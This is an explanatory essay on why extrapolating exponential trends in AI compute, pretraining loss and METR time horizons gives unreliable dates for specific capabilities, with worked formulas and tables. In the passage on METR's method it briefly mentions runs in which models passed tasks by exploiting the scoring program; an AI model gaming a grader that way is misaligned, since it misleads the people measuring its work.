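# Exponential Trend Extrapolation in AI Capability Growth and Why It Is Unreliable as a Timeline for Specific Capabilities

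## How a growth curve is turned into a date

Trend extrapolation is a common way to forecast a technology. The forecaster finds a quantity that has grown at a steady rate, assumes the rate will hold, and calculates when the quantity will reach some value of interest. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of the chipmaker Intel, did this for the density of components on a chip, and his observation held for more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* Many of the dates people now quote for future AI systems, such as the year in which a model will do a month of programming unaided, come from this method.

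In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) used measurements of how long a task AI models could finish with an 80% chance of success. They fitted a curve to models released from 2019 to 2025, on which that length doubles about every seven months, and extended it to 2030. By that year, they project, AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 200 times more capable than GPT-5, which followed in August 2025. The 5,000 comes from the little over twelve doublings that fit in the seven years or so between GPT-4 and 2030. O'Neill and colleagues say it "remains to be seen" whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

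The projection is easier to judge in its original units, the time a task takes a person. The measurements come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. In a revision of its figures, METR (2026) estimated that the original GPT-4 had an even chance of completing tasks of about 3.5 minutes. Five thousand times 3.5 minutes is about 290 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work. The forecast is therefore that around 2030 a model will have an even chance of finishing a self-contained software job that takes a person seven weeks. At the stricter 80% success rate, the job would be shorter. This is a large and fairly definite claim, but it is a good deal narrower than "5,000 times more capable".

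In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, published a widely read essay titled *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026, and that at least one would match human experts across many industries by the end of that year. METR's scale covers the first prediction but not the second, for which he relied on a separate OpenAI test of professional tasks. In November 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a "naive extrapolation" put full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems carry on AI research by themselves, perhaps less than a year away. The same post lists ways the estimate could fail, including bottlenecks and measurement errors.

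### The terms and the formula

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. If the present value is x₀ and the doubling time is D, the value after a time t is

x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/D).

Kucharski's *Exponentially counterintuitive* gives two rules of thumb for exponential growth. Something that grows by x% per period doubles in roughly 72/x periods, and ten doublings make about a thousandfold increase. By these rules, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows by about 10% a month and increases about a thousandfold in just under six years.

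Forecasters usually draw such growth on a logarithmic plot, where equal distances up the vertical axis represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. On this plot, exponential growth is a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. A straight line is easy to extend, which partly explains why the method is both appealing and risky.

The vertical axis may show training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. O'Neill and colleagues put its doubling time at five to six months for leading models between 2010 and 2024. The axis may instead show scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. But a single benchmark makes a poor trend line. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models learn to ace a benchmark soon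 after it appears, and researchers then write a harder one whose scores cannot be compared with the old scores.

METR addresses this problem with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It is not the length of time a model can run unattended, a common confusion that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects in its first answer to readers.

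Three more terms will recur. The overall trend is the growth over time of a general measure such as compute or time horizon. A milestone is the particular capability or result whose date someone wants to know. The threshold is the value of the overall measure at which the forecaster assumes the milestone will arrive. Setting x(t) equal to the threshold and solving for t gives the date formula:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present value).

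The logarithm to base 2 simply counts the doublings between here and there.

Suppose the milestone is a model that can do a year of a person's work as a single task, and a forecaster sets the threshold at a time horizon of 2,000 hours, or fifty 40-hour weeks. The forecaster could start from METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That estimate is 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The threshold is about 167 times the estimate, which is 7.4 doublings (log₂ 167), or about 52 months at a doubling time of seven months.

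But seven months is only one estimate of the doubling time. METR's revision found 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is the source of a 3.6-month estimate, which shortens the wait to 27 months. The table shows the formula's result for each doubling time.

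| Doubling time | Basis | Wait from 12 to 2,000 hours | Date, counting from February 2026 | Extra wait if the true threshold is 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | round figure, as in O'Neill and colleagues | 52 months | mid-2030 | 23 months |
| 196 days | METR, 2019–2025 | 48 months | early 2030 | 21 months |
| 131 days | METR, since 2023 | 32 months | autumn 2028 | 14 months |
| 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues | 27 months | spring 2028 | 12 months |
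| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 22 months | late 2027 | 10 months |

METR rounds its doubling time of 196 days to seven months, and even that rounding changes the final date by four months.

The last column shows how a mistake about the threshold changes the date. If the milestone needs a horizon ten times longer than the forecaster assumed, the date slips by log₂ of 10, or 3.3 doublings, whatever the starting point. If it needs a horizon ten times shorter, the date is earlier by the same amount. A mistake about the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion, so halving the doubling time halves the wait. Ramez Naam, who thinks the usual projections badly overstate what models do in practice, accepts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even a hundredfold discrepancy is only about seven doublings under exponential growth.

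If growth continues at the same rate, a forecaster who is wrong about the difficulty of a task by a factor of ten is wrong about the date by a year or two. That is short on the scale of history, but it matters to anyone who has to plan around the date, since an error of 23 months on a forecast of 52 is nearly half the forecast. If the curve levels off before the higher threshold, the delay has no limit.

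The formula can also give a date that is too late. METR's revised estimate of the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, is one hour. A 12-hour horizon was 3.6 doublings away, which at the seven-month doubling time METR published in March 2025 would take 25 months, until March 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 12-hour horizon more than a year before that.

### Four premises

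Written out in full, the inference from a curve to a date is an argument with four premises:

1. The measure has grown exponentially.
2. It will go on doing so until the date given.
3. A known value of the measure marks the specific capability.
4. The capability, once present, brings the result.

A forecaster might conclude from the first row of the table that software firms will stop hiring junior programmers in mid-2030. Past measurements support the claim that time horizons have grown exponentially. The forecaster also assumes that this growth will continue at the same rate for four more years, that a 2,000-hour horizon on METR's tasks is what a junior programmer's job requires, and that firms will promptly replace junior programmers once they can. Most published versions of this argument state the growth rate and the date but not these assumptions.

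The data cover only past growth, and disputes about that growth concern what the data measure and which curve fits them best. Extending the curve into the future is a separate step, and a good fit to the past does not justify it. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* gives the example of Anthropic's revenue, which was growing at an annualised 8,400%, doubling roughly every two months. At that rate, one company's sales would soon equal the output of the whole world economy. The growth was real, but nobody should accept the extension, because we know revenue has a ceiling. No one can point to such an obvious ceiling for time horizons, so extending their trend is more defensible, though still not safe.

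As of May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing set of tasks. In the worked example, the trend reaches that limit after only 0.4 of a doubling, from 12 hours to 16, and the other seven doublings needed to reach 2,000 hours lie beyond it.

The claim about a threshold is the one readers most often supply without noticing. If the milestone is a 2,000-hour horizon on tasks like METR's, that claim is true by definition and the forecast depends only on the curve. But few people care about that milestone. They want to know when AI will design a drug, run a laboratory, or do a particular job, and then somebody has to say which value on the scale corresponds to it. METR declines to do this. It explains that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs, since its tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear success criteria,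 and the human times come from people with about as much context as a new hire. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude is 3.3 doublings, so a range of three would spread the dates for different kinds of work across almost six years if the doubling time is seven months, and about three years if it is 3.6 months.

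According to Second Thoughts, readers made this leap in 2025, when they took METR's original study as confirmation that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI able to replace most workers, would arrive within five years. The study did not propose a threshold for AGI.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND survey of forecasting methods that language models largely drafted under the direction of human researchers. It separates the moment when a capable system first exists from its deployment in ordinary products and workflows, and both of these from measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right. The gaps between these stages are hard to estimate. Productivity gains across American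 manufacturing came two to four decades after the sector first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

The date depends on all four premises. If a forecaster gave each an 80% chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all four hold would be 41%. The remaining 59% includes earlier dates as well as later ones. The milestone could arrive early if growth speeds up or if it requires much less than the forecaster supposed. A result can even come before the full capability if a weaker model working with people is enough to produce it. Finding a false premise therefore removes the reason for believing the date, but doesn't by itself show whether the date should be earlier or later.

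### Why people find it persuasive

The inference has real merits, which explain its popularity. It is simple, requiring only a present value, a doubling time and a threshold, and anyone who disagrees can change one of the three and see how the date changes. Expert surveys and intuitions about the nature of intelligence offer nothing comparable. Sarma and colleagues write that the method is grounded in observable data and has a reasonable historical record in neighbouring fields, most notably with Moore's law, but that it "assumes continuity" and so cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau.

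METR's chart also appeared when people were eager for a single long-run trend in AI progress. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI takeoff, has called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin quotes and disputes that judgement in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. The Indian Express reports that researchers and Wall Street investors study the same chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or slowing down.

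The curve is also useful because its predictions can be checked along the way. A 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and a seven-month doubling time imply 24 hours by September 2026 and 48 by April 2027, and anyone with a good enough test can check whether models keep to this schedule. Kucharski recommends writing down predictions about exponential processes because people who failed to imagine the growth tend to forget afterwards that they failed. However, these checks test the growth much more than the threshold. The horizon can double on schedule for years while the assumption that 2,000 hours is enough for a given job remains untested until the horizon reaches that length.

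People also have poor intuition for compounding. O'Neill and colleagues quote the physicist Albert Bartlett, who called our inability to understand the exponential function the greatest shortcoming of the human race, and they warn that people who expect linear change will underestimate AI. Schrittwieser's essay compares this to the first weeks of Covid-19, when case counts were small and many people dismissed what the growth rate implied. This is a good reply to someone whose only objection is that the projected numbers sound absurd, but it is not evidence that a particular curve will continue. O'Neill and colleagues describe exponential growth as "ultimately unsustainable", because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. Someone who understands exponential growth would therefore expect the curve to climb faster than intuition suggests and to stop at some point.

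## Exponential growth in computing, spending and efficiency, and what it buys

A trend in AI capability is easier to trust if we know what drives it, and the usual explanation is growth in computing power. Companies train each generation of models with several times the computing power of the last, and models trained with more have generally been better. If computing power is the cause, forecasters can look for evidence about the next few years in chip orders, electricity contracts and company budgets, instead of relying only on the shape of the curve.

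Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, makes this case in full. By default, Epoch looks at how an input has grown, asks why, and assumes the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason it won't. It expects the growth to be exponential because a quantity grows exponentially when its increase is proportional to its current size. AI plausibly has a loop of this kind, in which better models bring in revenue and investment, the money pays for larger clusters of chips, and the clusters train better models. The loop can also reverse, since investors who stop seeing better models will stop paying for larger clusters.

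### Where the computing comes from

If we ignore chips standing idle, the training compute of a model is a product of three things:

training compute = spending on chips × chip performance per dollar × length of the training run.

Training compute is the product of spending on chips, performance per dollar and the length of the training run, so their growth rates multiply. Suppose a lab spends 2.5 times as much on chips each year, each dollar buys 1.4 times the performance, and runs get 25% longer. Training compute then grows by 2.5 × 1.4 × 1.25, or about 4.4 times a year. These three rates are round numbers for illustration, but their product fits the measured growth, which Epoch AI puts at four to five times a year since 2010. At that pace, a thousandfold increase takes between four and five years, which is why Epoch AI forecasts that the largest models of 2030 will have 1,000 times the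 training compute of the largest in 2025.

The table gives Epoch AI's growth rates for several inputs, with the doubling times and five-year increases that follow from them.

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time | Increase over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | 4–5× | 5–6 months | 1,000–3,100× |
| Revenue of leading AI labs | 3× | 7.6 months | 240× |
| Size of training datasets | 2.7× | 8.4 months | 140× |
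| Installed capacity of leading AI chips | 2.3× | 10 months | 64× |
| Power demand of frontier AI | 2.1× | 11 months | 41× |
| Energy demand of AI in general | 1.6× | 18 months | 10× |

These rates cannot all hold for long. Training runs are growing about twice as fast each year as the stock of chips, so each record run takes up a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI acknowledges this but points out that a frontier run uses only about 2.5% of installed capacity while it lasts, which leaves room for growth. But the stock of chips grows only 64-fold over five years, so a run a thousand times larger than today's would need nearly sixteen times the share, or 39% of the world's leading AI chips. If the run also lasted twice as long, it would need about 20%.

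That is conceivable for 2030, though several companies will want those chips at once, and most of the chips will be serving customers. The share is unlikely to go much higher. Once it stops rising and runs stop getting longer, training compute can grow only as fast as the stock of chips, so its doubling time would lengthen from five or six months to ten.

### Doing more with the same computing

Labs also find training methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations. Forecasters treat this as extra computing. If this year's methods need a third of the operations that last year's needed, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so if a lab's training compute grew 4.4-fold in the same year, its effective compute grew about 13-fold.

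Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure than hardware or spending. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) collects some early attempts. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that newer methods could match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network, with 44 times less compute. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that algorithms and hardware had contributed about equally to performance.

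A cleaner example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speed-up in 82 steps. Over roughly two years, that means training became between five and six times faster each year. But the contestants are tuning one small model for one fixed task, and their tricks may not all help in training a frontier model.

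Many innovations improve efficiency much only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a network design called mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Davidson also guesses at how companies calculate their efficiency gains. A lab trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, works out that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, and reports a gain of about three times. Rumours of tenfold annual gains probably come from calculations like this one. In Davidson's example, the same new methods would have shown a gain of only 2.5 times if the lab had kept to its 2025 budget of 10²⁵ operations.

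Part of the efficiency gain comes from the growth in compute, so multiplying the growth rates as if they were independent hides a risk. Epoch AI adds that researchers may need growing compute to discover new methods. If growth in training compute slowed from 4.4 times a year to 2.3, and that reduced efficiency gains from three times a year to 2.5, effective compute would grow by less than six times a year instead of 13. Davidson thinks the correction is small when a lab measures its progress every few months, and the invented figures support this, but a chip shortage lasting years would have more time to slow efficiency gains. If the rumours of tenfold efficiency gains are right, however, effective compute has been growing more than 40-fold a year, and the standard estimates are far too low.

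### What a scaling law promises

Scaling laws connect all this computing to results. Researchers train a series of models, each with more compute than the last, measure each one's pretraining loss (how badly it predicts text it has not seen) and fit a curve to the points:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because the next word in a text is not always predictable. The rest of the loss, A·C^(−α), is the reducible part. The constant A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

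With α = 0.05, a typical value for language models, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

If compute grows 4.4-fold a year, the reducible loss falls by about 7% a year, and if effective compute grows 13-fold a year, it falls by about 12%. Each reduction is a percentage of the remaining loss, so the absolute improvement gets a little smaller every year. A lab that keeps the same training recipe and quadruples its compute every year should therefore see its loss curve flatten gradually.

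Exponential growth in the inputs lowers loss by steady, slightly shrinking amounts, and nothing in the formula implies exponential growth in capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar point in an essay that Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes and criticises, writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, so on this account exponential growth in resources produces linear growth in intelligence. Altman adds that the economic value of steadily rising intelligence is super-exponential, but that is a claim about the economy and needs its own evidence.

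Anyone who forecasts exponential growth in what models can do has to link loss to a measure that does grow exponentially, such as METR's time horizon. If the horizon has doubled every seven months while training compute has doubled every five and a half, the horizon has grown roughly as the 0.8 power of compute. That exponent comes from comparing the two trends, and no scaling law predicts it. It will hold only if everything else that improved alongside compute keeps improving at the same pace relative to compute.

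If it does hold, and growth in training compute slows to the pace of the chip stock, the horizon would double about every 13 months. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one would then take nearly eight years if the slowdown starts at once, compared with 52 months at the old pace.

### OpenAI's loss record

Outsiders mostly had to guess at the pretraining loss of leading models until November 2026, when OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In it, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity (another name for the same loss) of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models are below 0.8. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of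 a word) has risen from 37% to 47%.

In METR's analysis of these data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how the trend is fitted, and METR's range is four to ten times, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Even a fourfold acceleration is the opposite of what a standard scaling law would predict with steadily growing compute.

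A straight line fits the years before the break poorly, however. The loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released in March 2023, then hardly moved for almost three years. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, and that improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. The slow line is thus an average of a quick drop and a long plateau. From GPT-4 to a model at 0.76 in the autumn of 2026, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, twice the slow rate and less than a third of the fast one.

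That pattern suggests OpenAI was catching up after a delay, which gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* should be the default explanation. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem, and then applied its accumulated research and unused computing in quick succession. Reports from the time are consistent with this explanation. In late 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described disappointing results from large training runs at three leading labs. It reported that OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, known internally as Orion, had improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion the following February as GPT-4.5.

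OpenAI's explanation is compatible with this one. OpenAI attributes the speed-up mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. If catching up is the main cause, the line should become less steep once the backlog is gone, but AI's contribution to AI research could keep it steep for longer.

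The best available check is the loss curve Anthropic published on 4 December 2026. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies test on different text, so the slopes aren't directly comparable. Still, Anthropic had no plateau and less of a surge, as we would expect if gw's explanation is right.

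Some of the shape may be an artefact. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the tokens a model predicts, may also have distorted the results. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one makes longer tokens, each is harder to guess, so the change could have hidden some real progress and made the plateau look flatter than it was. But the change came nearly two years before the break, so it cannot have produced the steep fall in 2026. Microsoft has since tested its own model on OpenAI's sample, with the same tokenizer, and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

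Forecasts that assumed a fixed rate of progress would have been too early or too late, depending on when they were made. Someone who extended the first drop in the spring of 2023 would have expected a loss of 0.76 by about the start of 2025, well over a year too early. Extending the slow line at the end of 2025 would have given a date around 2032, about six years too late.

These failures are consistent with scaling laws. A scaling law describes one training recipe, and better methods can lower A or raise α. The law also treats compute, C, as an input, and a lab may be unable to use more compute well even when it has the chips. OpenAI published losses without the compute behind each model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company quickly increased compute or found a better training recipe. A forecaster who holds A and α fixed and lets C grow at a constant rate assumes there will be no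 more surprises in either training methods or usable compute.

The problem is worse because OpenAI does not know the floor, E, for its own code. With α = 0.05, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 corresponds to about 280 times the effective compute if the floor is 0.3, and to about 9,000 times if it is 0.5. These floors are only examples, but they show that one cannot infer the size of an advance from the loss alone. OpenAI expects that near the floor, progress on this measure will appear to slow while each small gain corresponds to a larger leap in intelligence.

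OpenAI also says that further transformative capabilities should appear at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, loss would reach that range in five or six months on the trend since February 2026, or in about three years on the older trend. OpenAI says it does not know what the capabilities will be, and thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Epoch AI had also said in 2025 that scaling could not be used to predict when general intelligence would arrive. It gave proving a substantive new theorem unaided as an example of a task on which models had yet to show much improvement with scale. OpenAI says groundbreaking results in mathematics began to arrive once it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

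### Capability without lower loss

After pretraining, labs put models through a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and teaches it, among other things, to work through a problem at length. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), the article in which Anthropic published its curve. His comparison of loss with a capability index, a single number that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, shows how much the second stage can add. The table gives four of his OpenAI examples, taken from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

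| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third in capability. The scores of three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also rose from 130 to 133 to 140 while their loss barely changed.

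The mismatch reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster. According to Techkoll, METR sees no matching break in the trend of either the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own index. Three METR researchers have offered a tentative explanation. Models also differ in how well they turn longer output into better answers, and progress on that can raise benchmark scores even when the loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models may have drawn first on one source of progress and then on the other, so their overall capability grew more smoothly than either source alone would suggest. This hypothesis fits the table above, but it comes from a research note that METR has reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports.

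If it is right, the smooth overall trend depends on a new source of improvement appearing when an old one fades, as has happened so far. Reinforcement learning can contribute only a limited amount in this way. Its compute could grow much faster than total training compute for a while because it started as a small share, but once its share is comparable with that of pretraining, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

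A leading lab can also ship better models without being at the top of the compute trend. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Because the figure includes small models, it is weak evidence about Anthropic's largest runs, but it is a reason not to judge a company's progress by compute alone.

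### What could end the growth

Epoch AI examined power, chips, data and money, and found no single compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. The largest training runs of 2030 would need gigawatts of power, approaching the average demand of a large city, but this looks manageable because companies can spread a run over several sites. The report puts AI data centres' share of global electricity use at that point at 1.2% in one place and a little over 2% in another. Either share is small globally, but the data centres would still be a large load for the local grids that supply them.

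Data is a more difficult constraint, because high-quality human writing is getting scarce while datasets have been growing 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI expects images, video and synthetic data to make up the shortfall. Reinforcement learning also helps, because a model generates training material as it works through problems, which in effect lets the lab use compute to produce data.

Money is the easiest constraint to calculate. Epoch AI estimates that a cluster for the largest models of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of American GDP. If spending then kept growing at the illustrative rate of 2.5 times a year for another five years, one cluster would cost nearly $20 trillion. Companies will not spend that much, so spending growth has to slow at some point in the early 2030s, however good the models are. It could slow much sooner if revenue, which had been tripling each year,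 fell behind costs.

Companies and governments may also choose to slow down. Epoch AI listed tight regulation as one way the trend could break, and by late 2026 some of the calls for restraint came from the labs themselves. OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measures, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for a new model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, to work on security and alignment first. It also asked Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post on the announcement, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one.

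Even if the delay is real, postponing one run by six weeks shifts a forecast by about six weeks. A wait that applied to every generation would matter more. If new generations otherwise came every six months, and work on the successor stopped during the wait, a rule of 60 to 90 days would cut the rate of new generations by a quarter to a third. A limit on pretraining loss might do less than it appears to, because labs would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, as Lorica reports from Anthropic's reply.

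The case for growth lasting until 2030 is that every physical constraint has a workaround, and companies with fast-growing revenue have the motive and the means to find it. Developers were already planning and building clusters in line with the trend when Epoch AI wrote. The case for an earlier slowdown is that the trend can continue only if investors stay confident, a single training run uses a fast-growing share of the world's chips, and efficiency keeps improving, which partly depends on the growth in compute.

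Growth seems more likely than not to continue at its current pace until about 2030, but unlikely to do so for long after that. A forecast for 2028 can draw on data centres that companies have already planned or begun to build. A forecast for 2035 needs another reason to expect the same pace, most obviously that better methods, perhaps found with AI's help, will make up for slower growth in chips and spending.

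## How growth in capability is measured

Scaling laws do not predict the length of the tasks a model can finish, so anyone who wants an exponential curve for capability has to measure one. Many forecasts use METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as an amount of human working time. This is easier to interpret than a test score, but METR needs several steps to convert test results into hours, and some of those steps affect the forecast.

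### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to jobs that take up to 30 hours, and a program scores each answer. Every task has to be one connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Debugging a complex system counts as one long task, because each repair exposes the next fault.

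METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, reports about four attempts per task. METR ignores the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average on a logarithmic scale. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For the 29% of tasks with no valid human time, METR uses an expert's estimate.

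Next, METR runs a model six times on each task, inside software that lets it use tools, and checks for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring program. The choice of software can affect the results. On the same tasks, METR estimated GPT-4o's horizon at 9.2 minutes with its old software and 6.0 minutes with its new software, and GPT-4o's scores differed by more than chance would explain.

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

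ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time a task takes a person and p is the probability that the model completes it. The constant α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is

h = 2^(α/β).

For a model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, the curve predicts a 65% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 35% chance on a four-hour task. Setting the left side to ln 4, or about 1.39, gives an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. The model's horizon therefore falls from two hours to 24 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%.

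Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line:

log₂(h) = a + b × (release date)

The slope b is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is 1/b years. The earlier steps do not use the release dates, and the procedure does not force the points to rise steadily. Nguyen and Fithian criticise other parts of the procedure but do not dispute the exponential growth.

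The logistic curve is a convenient choice. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical puzzles solved by programming and compares it with a simpler rule, in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time a human needs. The rule is p = 2^(−t/h), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon. The two methods rank the models in nearly the same order and give horizons of similar size. The paper treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the humans and the tasks, not as fixed properties of a model.

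### What the measurements have found

Time Horizon 1.1 gives the same seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025 as METR's original study of March 2025. For models since 2023, it lowers the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. The two calculations used mostly the same models, but METR had changed the tasks, mainly by adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53.

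| Model | Horizon on the old suite | Horizon on the new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The new suite lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised those of the four newer models in the table, which makes the trend line steeper. Between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, released 32 months later, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on the new one. METR considers the new suite an improvement, but thinks the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and that METR is now measuring a slightly different quantity.

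In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published the update with the 3.6-month doubling time, which uses an even larger task suite. That is about 110 days, between METR's earlier estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These recent estimates differ by weeks, but all are much shorter than seven months. The doubling time may still be shrinking, or growth may have switched once from a slower rate to a faster one, and the two possibilities imply different shapes for the curve.

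### Why the newest models are the hardest to measure

METR can find a model's 50% point only if the suite contains enough tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of such tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The suite was close to saturation, the point at which the best models solve nearly all of a benchmark's tasks and it can no longer distinguish between them.

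Saturation widens the range of estimates, as a simplified case shows. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and 70% of eight-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 24 hours. With 75% success on the eight-hour tasks, it would reach 50% at about 113 hours. The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so a difference of five percentage points is one or two tasks. METR fits its curves to the whole suite, so they are less sensitive to one or two results, but the 50% point of a very capable model still lies beyond most of the data.

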